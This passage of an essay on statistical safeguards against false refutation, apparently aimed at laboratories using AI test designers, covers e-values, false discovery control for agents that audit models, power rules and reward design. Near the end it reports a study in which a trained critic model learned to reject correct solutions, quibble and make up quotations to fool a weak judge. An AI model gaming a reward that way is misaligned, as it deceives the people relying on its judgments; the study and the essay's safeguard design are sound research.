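### Making the Proposer's hypothesis the null

To protect a hypothesis from false refutation, the laboratory has to make it the null hypothesis and bet against it. Every prediction tested must then follow from the Proposer's hypothesis rather than from its denial. A Test designer would therefore need to check whether the prediction must be true if the main hypothesis is true, whereas POPPER's design agent checks whether an experiment's null hypothesis would be true if the main hypothesis were false.

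Many of POPPER's experiments would fail this check. GRAP2 could regulate interleukin-2 without the activity of the two genes rising and falling together across tissues, because other genes also affect interleukin-2. A missing correlation therefore wouldn't refute the hypothesis that GRAP2 regulates interleukin-2. The hypothesis also doesn't specify a smallest predicted effect (δ).

The claim "10 grams of X raise yield in ethanol by at least 2 points" specifies a minimum effect. For each test, the p-value is the chance of seeing a rise as small as the observed one, or smaller, if the true rise were exactly 2 points. Suppose the laboratory runs tests with 50 batches per group.

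| Test | Observed rise | p-value | e-value (κ = 0.5) | Running product | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 points | 0.012 | 4.5 | 4.5 | Inconclusive |
| 2 | 0.4 points | 0.023 | 3.3 | 15 | Inconclusive |
| 3 | 0.8 points | 0.067 | 1.9 | 29 | Refuted |

The laboratory didn't have to plan the third test at the start. If the claim is true, the chance that a series of such tests will ever refute it is still at most 5%. The tests can be small, because when the claim is true, neither a weak test nor a strong one is expected to increase the capital. But the dose and measurements have to match the claim, as they do in a single test.

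*ALL-IN meta-analysis* (2021), which multiplies betting scores across clinical trials, already includes a bet against a hypothesis that predicts an effect. In its example, the null hypothesis is that a vaccine prevents 30% of cases. If the vaccinated and unvaccinated groups are the same size, about 70 of every 170 infections should be among vaccinated people. The bet pays off if the vaccine works better than this, but someone could equally bet that it works worse, to refute a claim that it prevents at least 30%.

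*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reversal to checking an AI agent's work. Another model scores each step the agent takes, and the null hypothesis is that the agent's final answer will be *correct*. The method calculates how many times more likely those scores are if the answer will be wrong than if it will be correct, and raises an alarm if this ratio gets too high. α therefore limits false alarms about correct work, the equivalent of false refutations. Sadhuka and colleagues note that users who care more about missed mistakes can swap the two hypotheses.

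Because they have to estimate this ratio, Ville's threshold of 1/α isn't guaranteed to keep the false-alarm rate below α. They instead set the threshold using past runs with known outcomes, which keeps the rate below α with high probability if new runs resemble the old ones. On one dataset, stopping suspicious runs early kept up to 90% of the agent's original accuracy with 80% of the tokens.

### DISCO and agents that audit other models

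So far, all the bets have been about one hypothesis. An agent that audits an AI model may test dozens, such as whether the model draws mostly orange cats or writes longer recipes in French than in English. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, measured how many of the patterns reported by agents without statistical tests were false. Averaged across tasks, the share ranged from about 40% to nearly 100%, depending on the method.

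The team first added a statistical filter called eBH, which controls the false discovery rate. If an agent may test up to K hypotheses, the filter accepts the k with the largest e-values, provided each is at least K/(α × k). It works even if the hypotheses are related, and it brought false discoveries down to around the 10% target. But it cut the number of true discoveries by 36% on average.

Part of this loss comes from having to fix K in advance. Suppose the laboratory allows for 100 hypotheses and α is 10%. To report five discoveries, the agent needs an e-value of at least 200 for each. If it had tested only 40 hypotheses and could set K to 40, it would need only 80 for each. But an agent that can see its e-values might stop adding hypotheses when stopping helps the ones it already has, so setting K to the number actually tested is not automatically valid.

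DISCO, the team's new method, uses the actual number but limits what the agent can see and do:

1. The agent picks a hypothesis, either a new one or one it has already tested.
2. It collects fresh outputs from the target model, and a statistical test turns them into a p-value.
3. DISCO converts the p-value and multiplies it into that hypothesis's running e-value. In the strict version, the part of the agent that chooses hypotheses sees only a rough range for the e-value, not the number or the model's outputs.
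4. DISCO stops testing a hypothesis once its e-value reaches 50 or it has been through three rounds.
5. When the budget runs out, DISCO applies the eBH filter, using the number of hypotheses actually tested and an adjusted α.

The agent can also abandon a hypothesis when bets on it are losing, but DISCO still counts that hypothesis in the total, so the agent can't improve its record by leaving out failures.

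Madras and colleagues ran DISCO on two text tasks and three image tasks, using models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. They checked each discovery with 100 new queries. The table shows averages per run. The "investigator" is an agent that keeps a research log and decides for itself what it has discovered.

| Method | Text: confirmed discoveries | Text: estimated share false | Images: confirmed discoveries | Images: estimated share false |
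|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator, no statistics | 4.0 | 27% | 3.5 | 53% |
| Investigator with eBH | 3.0 | 2% | 2.4 | 10% |
| Similar to DISCO, but K fixed in advance | 4.4 | 1% | 4.1 | 0% |
| DISCO | 7.1 | 0% | 6.9 | 1% |
| Separate 10% limit for each hypothesis | 7.9 | 1% | 5.9 | 1% |

DISCO found over 60% more confirmed patterns than the version with a fixed K. The method in the last row limits the error for each hypothesis separately, which doesn't guarantee a low share of false discoveries. Surprisingly, it worked about as well on the real models, probably because the agents often guessed right. It failed in the team's simulations, where real patterns were rare, so a laboratory shouldn't rely on it when most hypotheses are false.

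DISCO's guarantee is also slightly weaker than a plain 10% limit. It holds with about 97% probability on average, because a false pattern occasionally reaches an e-value of 50 by chance.

What counts as a "discovery" depends on the null hypothesis. Suppose a Proposer claims that a model draws orange cats at least 40% of the time. If that claim is the null, a false discovery is a false refutation, and DISCO limits the share of false refutations. If the agent itself suggests a pattern and the null is that the pattern doesn't exist, DISCO limits the share of false validations instead.

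### The cost in power

Being able to add tests at any time makes each test less powerful. Suppose the Proposer claims that X raises yield by at least 2 points, but X does nothing. Suppose also that the laboratory can use 64 batches per group. Every method in the table limits false refutations to 5%.

| Method | Chance of correctly refuting the claim |
|---|---|
| Exclusion rule, analysed once | 88% |
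| Likelihood ratio, checked after every pair of batches | about 75% |
| Likelihood ratio, checked once | 64% |
| p-value converted at κ = 0.5, checked once | 35% |

The likelihood ratio here is the probability of the data if X does nothing, divided by their probability if X adds exactly 2 points. It is also an e-value, and it grows faster than the converted p-value because it is computed against a specific alternative. POPPER can't easily use it, because its agents would need a statistical model of each new dataset.

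Checking after every pair takes fewer batches than the table suggests, because the laboratory can stop early. If X does nothing and the laboratory keeps going until it refutes the claim, it will need about 51 batches per group on average, fewer than the 64 in the single test. Some runs will take much longer, so to match the single test's 88% power, the laboratory would have to allow up to about 95 batches per group. If the claim is true, the capital will usually never reach 20, so the laboratory needs a limit on the number of batches. If it reaches that limit without refuting the claim, the result is inconclusive.

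Laboratories can recover some of the lost power by lowering the threshold. De la Peña and colleagues show how to calculate a lower threshold that still keeps the error rate at α. They also show that it can be lower still if the laboratory commits to a maximum number of tests. With converted p-values at κ = 0.5, a threshold of 10 keeps the error rate at 5% for unlimited tests, because the capital overshoots the threshold. For at most five tests, a threshold of about 5 is enough. These thresholds raise the chance that the first 64-batch test refutes the false claim from 35% to 51% with unlimited tests, or to 69% with at most five. The laboratory can still stop before the fifth test, but a sixth could push the error rate above 5%.

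At a threshold of 5, a single test needs a p-value of 0.01, the same as under Bonferroni's correction for five tests. But e-values also let several moderately small p-values add up to a refutation. If the laboratory knows that it will run only one test, the exclusion rule is better. E-values are most useful when a hypothesis will stay open to new tests from people who haven't agreed on a plan.

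## Requiring enough power before a test counts

The exclusion rule and e-values both keep the chance of a false refutation at 5% or less, even for a small test, but such a test can still be nearly useless. Suppose the Proposer claims that X raises yield by at least 2 points, and the Test designer makes one batch with X and one without. Under the exclusion rule, this test has at most a 5% chance of refuting the claim if the claim is true, and only about a 10% chance if X does nothing. A minimum-power rule keeps such tests out by requiring each test to have a stated chance, often 80%, of refuting the claim if X does nothing.

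### Severe testing

The argument for a power rule comes from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. According to *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2019), a claim passes a severe test only if someone has done something that would probably have refuted it if it were false. *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction* (Mayo and Spanos, 2006) splits this into two conditions. The data must agree with the claim, and the test must have been very likely to produce a worse fit if the claim were false. A high exam score is good evidence that a student knows the material only if a student who didn't know it would rarely score so high.

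A refutation has to meet the same standard. Refuting "X adds at least 2 points" means concluding that X adds less than 2 points. If the laboratory observes no rise, the data fit that conclusion. The second condition depends on how often the experiment would have shown a rise if X really added 2 points. It would have done so 79% of the time with five batches per group and 99% with fifty. Failing to find the effect therefore counts heavily against the hypothesis only in the larger experiment.

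Mayo and Spanos call this probability the severity with which the conclusion passes. The exclusion rule refutes the hypothesis exactly when the severity of "X adds less than 2 points" is above 95%. Power is the severity in the worst case, when the result only just misses significance, so a laboratory can calculate it before seeing any data. Jerzy Neyman, who helped develop the theory of power, used it similarly in the 1950s. He wrote that a non-significant result confirms nothing if the test had only a slim chance of detecting the discrepancy, but that a chance above 95% would make the situation "radically different".

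A result can rule out a large effect but give little evidence about a small one. In an example from Mayo and Spanos, the null hypothesis is that an average is 12 or lower, the standard error is 0.2, and the observed average is 12.3, which is not significant. Suppose a researcher concludes that the true average is at most 12.1. If it were exactly 12.1, the observed average would be higher than 12.3 only 16% of the time, so this conclusion has a severity of 16%. The conclusion that the average is at most 13 has a severity of 99.97%.

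Some critics reject severity. Mayo (2025) discusses their appeal to the Likelihood Principle, which holds that the evidence depends only on how probable each hypothesis makes the observed data, so other results the test might have produced are irrelevant. For one honestly reported test, the disagreement makes little practical difference, because a small test is weak evidence on either view. If the laboratory tests five batches per group and observes no rise, that result is 1.4 times as likely if X does nothing as if X adds 2 points. With fifty batches per group, it is 23 times as likely.

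### Why power can't replace the exclusion rule

Even if a laboratory required 80% power, the non-detection rule would still falsely refute 20% of the hypotheses whose effect is exactly δ, the smallest predicted effect. Some of those refutations would go against the data. With fifty batches per group, a rise of 1.2 points just misses significance, so the rule refutes the claim that X adds 2 points. Yet 1.2 is closer to 2 than to zero, so the data favour an effect of 2 points over no effect by almost two to one. Mayo's *How Not to Corrupt Power* (2018) discusses a similar case from the epidemiologist Sander Greenland and replies that high power never justified accepting "no effect", only concluding that the effect is smaller than the one the test could reliably detect.

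With very large tests, the non-detection rule has the opposite problem and can fail to refute a false claim. Hoenig and Heisey (2001) point out in *The Abuse of Power* that the more precise an experiment is, the closer the observed difference must be to zero to count as non-significant. With 2,000 batches per group, an observed rise of 0.3 points is significant, so the non-detection rule doesn't refute "X adds at least 2 points". The exclusion rule correctly refutes it, because the upper bound on the effect is only 0.5 points.

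### What power adds to the exclusion rule

Under the exclusion rule, requiring a minimum power raises the chance that a single test refutes a false hypothesis. It doesn't lower the chance that the test refutes a true one, which is already at most 5%. The table shows the verdicts when X does nothing and δ is half a standard deviation.

| Batches per group | Refuted (correct) | Inconclusive | Survived (wrong) | Share of refutations that are correct, if half of hypotheses are false | Same, if a tenth are false |
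|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 75% | 5% | 80% | 30% |
| 20 | 47% | 48% | 5% | 90% | 51% |
| 50 | 80% | 15% | 5% | 94% | 64% |
| 87 | 95% | 0% | 5% | 95% | 68% |

*The last two columns assume that each false hypothesis has no effect and each true one has an effect of exactly δ*

The smallest experiment is inconclusive three times out of four, so most tests of that size are wasted unless someone later combines their data. Its refutations are also less trustworthy, as they are under the departure rule.

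Requiring a minimum power also limits how many tests can be run with a fixed number of batches. With 1,000 batches, a Test designer could run 100 of the smallest tests but only ten with fifty batches per group. Running ten tests instead of 100 cuts the expected number of false refutations by 90%. Correcting for multiple tests wouldn't have this effect if each hypothesis is tested only once.

### Calculating power before the test

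For the exclusion rule, the number of batches needed in each group is

n = 2 × (z_α + z_power)² × σ² / (δ − θ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation of single batches and θ is the true effect assumed for the calculation, usually zero. The z values come from the normal distribution. For α = 5% and 80% power they are 1.645 and 0.842. If δ is half a standard deviation, then

n = 2 × (1.645 + 0.842)² / 0.5² ≈ 49.5

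so the laboratory needs 50 batches per group. If it divides α among 20 tests, α for each is 0.0025 and z_α rises to 2.807. The answer is then 107 batches per group for each test. Estimating σ from the same batches adds one or two more.

| Smallest predicted effect (δ) | One test | Each of 5 tests | Each of 20 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 standard deviations | 20 | 32 | 42 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 81 | 107 |
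| 0.2 | 310 | 502 | 666 |

*Batches per group for 80% power when the true effect is zero, with α = 5% divided equally among the tests*

Correcting for twenty tests roughly doubles the number of batches each test needs, so the full programme at δ = 0.5 takes 4,280 batches instead of 2,000. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, gives 70 per group for a single test at δ = 0.5, because an equivalence test has to rule out large effects in both directions.

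Power depends heavily on the assumed true effect, so the two should always be reported together. If X adds 1 point and the Proposer claimed at least 2, the claim is still false, but a test with 50 batches per group would refute it only 35% of the time. Reaching 80% would take 198 batches per group.

The formula also assumes that batches vary independently. When they don't, the laboratory can simulate the experiment:

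1. Generate data in which the hypothesis is true, with X adding exactly 2 points and the scatter resembling that of past batches.
2. Run the planned analysis and record the verdict.
3. Repeat this several thousand times. The share of "refuted" verdicts is the chance of a false refutation, and the share of "survived" verdicts is the power to detect the predicted effect.
4. Repeat everything with X adding nothing. The share of "refuted" verdicts is now the power to refute a false claim.

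Suppose the laboratory makes five batches a day, with X on ten days and without it on another ten, and a quarter of the variance comes from differences between days, such as humidity. The formula still gives a power of 80%. In a simulation, an analysis that ignores the days would refute a true hypothesis about 12% of the time instead of 5%. Comparing daily averages brings that rate back to 5%, but the power is then only about 52%. The easiest solution is to make batches with and without X on the same day.

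### Power calculated from the observed effect

Some researchers calculate power after the experiment by assuming that the true effect equals the observed one. Hoenig and Heisey found articles recommending some form of after-the-fact power calculation in 19 journals, and at least two journals requested such calculations as a matter of policy. For a one-sided test at the 5% level, this "observed power" is

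observed power = Φ(z_p − 1.645)

where z_p is the observed effect divided by its standard error. Since z_p also determines the p-value, anyone who knows the p-value can already work out the observed power. A p-value of exactly 0.05 always gives 50%.

The table shows three possible results from the experiment with fifty batches per group.

| Observed rise | p-value (null: no rise) | Observed power | Upper bound on the effect | Verdict on "at least 2 points" |
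|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 points | 0.07 | 44% | 2.5 points | Inconclusive |
| 0.6 points | 0.23 | 19% | 1.9 points | Refuted |
| 0 points | 0.50 | 5% | 1.3 points | Refuted |

Observed power falls as the evidence against the hypothesis gets stronger. A Proposer could use observed power to dismiss almost any refutation, because a non-significant result in such a test always has an observed power below 50%. The power to detect the predicted 2 points is 80% in all three rows.

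Replication Index correctly objects that observed power isn't useless just because it is a transformation of the p-value, since many useful statistics are transformations of one another. But for the reader of a single test, observed power adds no information to the p-value. Mayo calls observed power "shpower" and says that critics have wrongly used its faults to discredit ordinary power, which stays valid after the experiment if it is calculated for an effect stated independently of the result.

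Hoenig and Heisey go further and argue that power calculations of either kind add nothing once researchers have a confidence interval. They are mostly right about interpreting a finished test, and the exclusion rule follows their advice by using the interval's upper bound. But researchers don't have the interval until they have run the experiment, so they can't use it to decide whether the experiment is worth running.

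### Positive controls and planted effects

A power calculation is reliable only if its assumptions are true. It won't reveal a broken instrument or a half-strength dose, either of which can make the exclusion rule refute a true hypothesis far more than 5% of the time. A positive control checks whether the experiment can detect an effect by including something already known to have one.

Drug regulators rely on this idea when a company wants to show that a new drug works about as well as an old one. The international guidance *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (FDA, 2001) defines "assay sensitivity" as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. Two drugs will look alike if both work, but also if the trial couldn't have shown a difference. Wrongly declaring them equivalent is a false refutation of the claim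 that they differ by at least δ.

One solution is a trial in which one group gets the new drug, another gets a drug known to work, and a third gets a placebo. If the known drug beats the placebo and the new one doesn't, the new drug is probably ineffective. If neither beats the placebo, the trial has shown nothing about the new drug. This design matters most for conditions such as depression and anxiety, where, according to the FDA, even effective drugs often fail to beat a placebo in well-run trials.

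The FDA also warns that researchers have less reason to prevent some errors when they hope to find no difference. Patients who skip their pills make two drugs look more alike, which helps a company hoping for that result, while imprecise measurements hurt the company by widening the confidence interval. The exclusion rule gives a Test designer the same incentives.

In the yield experiment, the positive control could be another compound, Y, which reliably adds 3 points. With fifty batches per group, a sound experiment would detect Y about 98% of the time. A compound that added 20 points would be a poor control, because even a very insensitive experiment would detect it.

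Besides detecting Y, the laboratory should check that Y's effect is about the usual size, which takes more batches. Suppose a fault in the apparatus halves every effect, so that Y adds 1.5 points instead of 3 and X adds 1 instead of 2. The experiment still detects Y 59% of the time, but the exclusion rule falsely refutes the hypothesis 35% of the time. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) similarly says that the known drug should beat the placebo by about as much as in earlier trials, and that companies should specify this check in advance. Checking Y can't reveal whether the supply of X has degraded, so the laboratory has to test that separately.

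If no suitable compound exists, the laboratory can simulate an effect instead. It takes 100 old batches made without X, splits them at random into two groups, adds 2 points to every yield in one group, and runs the Test designer's finished analysis. Over many random splits, the analysis should refute "at least 2 points" no more than 5% of the time. With nothing added, it should refute it at least 80% of the time. This check uses the real scatter between batches, so it doesn't depend on the Test designer's estimate of σ. Someone else could also check the measurements by secretly adding a weighed amount of product to some batches before the Test designer measures them.

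Planted effects suit AI agents because most of an agent's experiment is code that anyone can rerun. The agent that announced a refutation from synthetic data on robot slip could have planted a signal as strong as those in real recordings and checked whether its models detected it.

Some journals already apply both requirements to registered reports, in which reviewers judge the plan before the researchers collect data. PsychOpen's *Registered Reports* requires at least 80% power in confirmatory analyses and a full description of any quality checks the study must pass. Reviewers who follow TU Delft's *Registered Reports Guidelines* assess whether the plan includes enough of these checks, including positive controls, to ensure that the results can test the hypothesis.

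### Objections to a minimum

If data are rare or expensive, a laboratory may be unable to reach 80% power. That figure is only a convention, and Etz (2014) quotes the statistician Richard Royall asking why researchers accept a 20% risk of missing an effect but only a 5% or 1% risk of a false positive. Under the exclusion rule, a laboratory could reasonably accept 50% power when data are scarce, which takes 22 batches per group instead of 50. If half of the hypotheses are false, the share of refutations that are correct falls only from 94% to 91%. If a tenth are false, it falls from 64% to 53%, which makes the lower power harder to justify.

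Lakens suggests that researchers whose theories don't specify a smallest effect can use the smallest one they have the resources to study. With 12 batches per group, the laboratory would have 80% power to rule out a rise of about 4 points. That result would be useful, but it wouldn't refute a Proposer who predicted a rise of 2 points. BMC Medicine's *Registered reports* offers a better compromise. It lets authors with limited resources set a maximum sample size if an inconclusive result would still be important to the field.

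Another objection is that the Test designer can inflate the assumed effect. Under the exclusion rule, the Proposer sets δ, but the Test designer still chooses the assumed true effect and the scatter, σ. Assuming either that X *lowers* yield by 2 points or that σ is 2 points instead of 4 cuts the required sample from 50 batches per group to 13. With 13 batches per group, the real power to refute a claim about a useless compound would be about 36%. A commenter on a blog post by Gelman (2017) noted that a power calculation with a made-up error term is almost meaningless. The laboratory should therefore fix the assumed true effect at zero and estimate σ from past batches. A wrong guess about σ mainly wastes batches. The upper bound depends on the scatter the laboratory observes, so the usual result is an inconclusive verdict rather than a false refutation.

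The Proposer can abuse the rule too, by naming a tiny δ or finding fault with every proposed test. With a maximum of 200 batches per group, the laboratory has 80% power only if δ is at least a quarter of a standard deviation, or 1 point of yield. A Proposer who claims a rise of at least 0.1 points can truthfully say that every test the laboratory can run is too weak. The laboratory should accept this objection and record the hypothesis as untested.

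Objections to a test need a deadline. JCR (2026), the *Journal of Consumer Research*'s guidelines for registered reports, recommends the format for controversial questions because it prevents people from "moving the goal posts" later, and because researchers then collect only data everyone has agreed will be informative. A Proposer who rejects a measure or a dose should also have to name an affordable alternative they would accept. If they name none, the laboratory can let a neutral reviewer decide.

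### Precision targets and pooling weak tests

A laboratory can instead require a certain precision, which takes no assumption about the true effect. For example, it could require the upper bound to be no more than half of δ (1 point for X) above the observed effect. Meeting this target takes 87 batches per group and almost rules out an inconclusive verdict, because an observed rise below 1 point refutes the hypothesis and one above 1 point lets it survive.

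A precision target also adjusts to the scatter. If batches vary more than expected, the laboratory keeps testing until the margin is small enough. This is much safer than stopping when a result becomes significant, because the decision to stop depends on the scatter and not on whether X seems to work. However, the precision target requires 87 batches per group, 74% more than the 50 needed for 80% power.

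Pooling is the best option when no single experiment can be large enough. Ten experiments with five batches per group have only 20% power each, but together they have 80%, the same as one experiment with fifty batches per group. Lakens notes that ruling out very small effects usually takes a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies. The chance of a false refutation stays at 5% as long as only the pooled analysis can refute the hypothesis.

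The pool has to include every experiment, whatever its result, and the experiments have to test the same prediction. If X works better in some laboratories than others, the standard error must also reflect that variation. Under these conditions, a minimum-power rule can apply to the pooled analysis and allow weak tests as contributions to it.

### Missing power analysis in AI research

In their August 2026 survey of AI research agents, Ding and colleagues describe underpowered designs as widespread, along with results from a single random seed and comparisons without an estimate of the scatter. Agents now run significance tests routinely, but calculating a p-value doesn't establish whether the test had enough power. According to the survey, power analysis is among the steps that current systems most often omit.

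This is a judgment from reading the literature, not a count. Ding and colleagues did not include power among the seven features they coded for each system, so their survey doesn't show what percentage of agents skip the calculation. They are also mainly worried about noise that looks like a discovery, whereas under the non-detection rule the same omission leads to false refutations.

A power calculation or a larger sample wouldn't fix some of the most common faults in agents' experiments. In the 800 runs Fei and colleagues examined, the judge found that 52.5% presented an experiment as testing a hypothesis it didn't test, and 69% relied on shortcuts such as validating a method on material where it couldn't fail. In 44.6%, the agent set a condition for disproof that couldn't be met.

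Asking another language model to read the finished report is a weak safeguard. Ding and colleagues cite work on finding which step in an agent's run caused an outcome. In that work, model judges did little better than chance, while rerunning the work with one step changed was far more reliable. Planted effects apply the same approach to an experiment by making one change for which the correct result is already known.

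## Admission rules and rewards for an AI test designer

A laboratory with an AI test designer can combine the safeguards described so far into one procedure for deciding, before a test runs, whether its result may count. The procedure limits the chance of refuting a true hypothesis, and its power requirement raises the chance of refuting a false one.

### From proposal to verdict

A test that fails one of these steps goes back to the Test designer, who can change it and submit it again.

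1. The Test designer registers the test before anyone runs it, including the conditions, measure, analysis and stopping point. The register keeps the tests that the laboratory refuses as well.
2. The Proposer checks that the hypothesis implies the prediction. A neutral reviewer settles any disagreement by a deadline.
3. The laboratory fixes the smallest predicted effect (δ), which the Proposer has already named, and the threshold. The test must use the exclusion rule, at a level that leaves room for all the other tests of the same hypothesis.
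4. The Test designer shows that, at this threshold, the test has at least 80% power to refute the hypothesis if there is no effect. The plan also includes a positive control.
5. The test takes its share of the hypothesis's 5% error budget. If no share is left, the test can't count.
6. A separate agent, whose reward doesn't depend on the verdict, runs the registered analysis.
7. A program compares the result with the threshold and returns "refuted", "survived" or "inconclusive".

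Before step 4, the laboratory has to decide how many shares to create, because power depends on the threshold. If it can't predict how many tests there will be, it can use e-values instead of shares.

AI systems already divide work in roughly this way. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) describes Station, an environment where AI agents do research together. Agents send proposals to a Supervisor agent, which the software bars from running experiments, and a separate coding agent writes and runs the code. But the Supervisor's job is to stop agents from drifting towards easier questions, and the agent that proposed an experiment still interprets the results. Station therefore shows that the division is practical but doesn't show whether it prevents false refutations.

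The agent in step 6 also has to report its uncertainty correctly, because the exclusion rule's error rate depends on it. In *SciResearch-Eval*, Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora (2026) asked nine models to measure a material's thermal properties with a simulator that sometimes lacked part of the real physics. When it did, seven of the models gave 95% ranges that contained the true value only 20% to 62% of the time, compared with 94% for GPT-6 Astra and 99% for Claude Fable 5.2. Asking the models for wider ranges didn't help. In one task, the simulator left out a glued joint, and its best fit looked almost perfect even though the conductivity was 12% too low. An agent that trusted such a fit could refute a true claim about conductivity, however strict the threshold.

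### Twelve tests of compound X

Suppose the Proposer claims that 10 grams of X raise yield in ethanol by at least 2 points, because X slows a side reaction. The claim is true, and the real rise is exactly 2 points. The laboratory creates five shares of 1% each and reserves two for tests that others may propose later. At the 1% level, a test needs 81 batches per group for 80% power.

The Test designer submits twelve tests. Each uses the exclusion rule, 81 batches per group, 10 grams of X and ethanol, unless the table lists a different setting.

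| Test | Decision | Chance of refuting the true claim if the test counted |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The standard test | Admitted | 1% |
| 2. X from a second supplier | Admitted | 1% |
| 3. A second laboratory | Admitted | 1% |
| 4. A different technician | Refused at step 5: no share left | 1% |
| 5. A solvent in which the side reaction never happens | Refused at step 2: the claim predicts nothing there | 80% |
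| 6. 5 grams of X | Refused at step 2: wrong dose | 23% |
| 7. δ raised to 4 points, with 21 batches per group | Refused at step 3: the Proposer named 2 points | 24% |
| 8. Any non-significant rise counts as refutation | Refused at step 3: non-detection rule | 20% |
| 9. More batches until the upper bound falls below 2 points | Refused at step 1: no fixed stopping point | Certain, given enough batches |
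| 10. Five batches per group | Refused at step 4: 6% power | 1% |
| 11. A quick assay that doubles the variance | Refused at step 4: 47% power | 1% |
| 12. Old batches that the designer has already analysed | Refused at step 1: registered too late | Up to the designer, who knows the result |

If all the tests except 9 and 12 had counted, the chance that at least one of them would refute the true claim would have been about 91%. With only the three admitted tests, that chance is at most 3%.

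Tests 4, 10 and 11 would rarely have refuted the claim. The laboratory refuses test 4 because every extra test adds to the total risk of a false refutation, and tests 10 and 11 because they would probably be inconclusive. The designer could fix test 11 by doubling the number of batches, if a share of the allowed risk were still available.

The separate agent then runs the three admitted tests. With 81 batches per group, each bound lies about 1.5 points from the observed rise.

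| Test | Observed rise | Range | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 points | 0.4 to 3.4 | Survived |
| 2 | 1.1 points | −0.4 to 2.6 | Inconclusive |
| 3 | 0.3 points | −1.2 to 1.8 | Inconclusive, because the positive control failed |

Test 3 would have refuted the claim, because its upper bound is below 2, but its control failed. The plan required the control, compound Y, to add at least 1.5 points. Compound Y normally adds 3 but added only 0.4, so something was wrong with the experiment. Test 3 still uses up its share. Otherwise, someone who disliked a result could find fault with the control and rerun the test without using another share.

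The hypothesis is refuted if any admitted test refutes it, and survives if none does and at least one has a lower bound above zero. The verdict here is "survived". If X did nothing, the chance of that verdict would also be at most 3%.

### What payment per refutation teaches

If the laboratory skips the admission procedure and gives a reward of 1 for each refutation, twelve tests of a true hypothesis earn up to 0.6 on average, even under the exclusion rule at the 5% level. A designer that faces no penalty for running more tests should therefore never stop testing.

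In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a critic with a similar incentive. One copy of a Gemini model solved mathematics problems, another criticised the solutions, and a weaker model judged whether each answer was correct. If the judge accepted a solution in six of eight votes, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The critic had instructions to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely conceded and instead quibbled over the wording of problems. Critics instructed to attack every solution learned the same behaviour, so the reward mattered more than the prompt.

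The critic behaved worse when the judge was easier to fool. It routinely made up quotations from the solution when the judge was deliberately weakened. In early runs without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing at length. The solver's accuracy still peaked at 74.7% with a critic, about two points higher than without one. Kenton and colleagues give the judge a single score that combines both kinds of error, so the score doesn't show how often the critic got a correct solution rejected.

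### Paying only after a repeat

A better rule rewards the Test designer only if someone else repeats the test on fresh batches and the repeat also refutes the hypothesis. If the repeat doesn't refute it, the designer receives a penalty L. The repeat uses the exclusion rule at the 5% level. It doesn't need a share of the error budget, because it can only confirm an earlier refutation.

If the hypothesis is true, the repeat refutes it at most 5% of the time, so a chance refutation earns on average

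0.05 × 1 − 0.95 × L = 0.05 − 0.95L

This is negative when L is above about 0.053. If the hypothesis is false and the repeat has 80% power, a correct refutation earns

0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × L = 0.8 − 0.2L

This is positive when L is below 4. If L is between 0.053 and 4, the designer therefore loses money on average from chance refutations and earns money from correct ones. At 20% power, a correct refutation earns an average of 0.2 − 0.8L, so L must be below 0.25 for the designer to profit.

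| Penalty L | Chance refutation | Correct refutation, 80% power | Correct refutation, 20% power | The designer gains from a repeat if its chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.05 | +0.80 | +0.20 | 0% |
| 0.053 | 0 | +0.79 | +0.16 | 5% |
| 0.25 | −0.19 | +0.75 | 0 | 20% |
| 1 | −0.90 | +0.60 | −0.60 | 50% |
| 4 | −3.75 | 0 | −3.00 | 80% |

The upper limit of 4 is too high in practice, because the designer doesn't know which refutations are correct. Suppose a tenth of the hypotheses are false, and the first test had 80% power at the 5% level. Then 64% of the first refutations are correct, and the repeat succeeds 53% of the time. The designer therefore loses money on average if L is above about 1.1. With a first test at the 1% level, as in the example, 90% of refutations are correct and the limit rises to about 2.6.

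The laboratory can relax the penalty, L, by applying it only when the repeat ends in "survived", not when it is inconclusive. With 50 batches per group, a chance refutation then earns 0.05 − 0.80L on average and a correct one earns 0.8 − 0.05L, so any L between about 0.06 and 16 makes chance refutations lose reward and correct ones gain it. With five batches per group, the limits are 0.25 and 4. A penalty of 1 therefore works at either size, whereas under the stricter rule correct refutations would lose reward on average whenever the repeat was weak. The laboratory should still choose the size of the repeat, because a designer who suspects that a refutation was luck would prefer a repeat too small to expose it.

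The repeat also has to be one particular test, chosen before it runs. *ULTRADISCOVERY* instead drops an explanation at its second failed prediction, however many predictions came before. If noise contradicts a true explanation's predictions 5% of the time, the explanation is dropped after only 40 predictions on average.

### Why the repeat can't use the non-detection rule

Suppose the laboratory counts the repeat as a success whenever it finds no significant effect. If X works and the repeat has 20% power, it will wrongly confirm the false refutation 80% of the time. The designer then earns 0.8 − 0.2L on average, the same as for a correct refutation under the exclusion rule with 80% power, so false refutations are profitable whenever the penalty L is below 4.

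A weaker repeat makes this worse. An experiment that can't detect any effect of X gives a non-significant result 95% of the time, whether or not X works. True and false refutations then earn the same reward, and no penalty can change that. Requiring high power would help, but the designer would still benefit from any hidden fault that made the repeat less sensitive.

### Making the Test designer stake something

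*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) studies a similar problem, in which a regulator (the principal) approves drugs based on trials that companies (the agents) pay for. A company that knows its drug is useless can still pay $10 million for a trial with a 5% chance of a false positive. If approval is worth $100 million, the company loses $5 million on average, so it won't run the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, it gains $40 million on average. If companies then tested twenty useless drugs for every effective one, and the trials had 80% power, 56% of the approved drugs would be useless.

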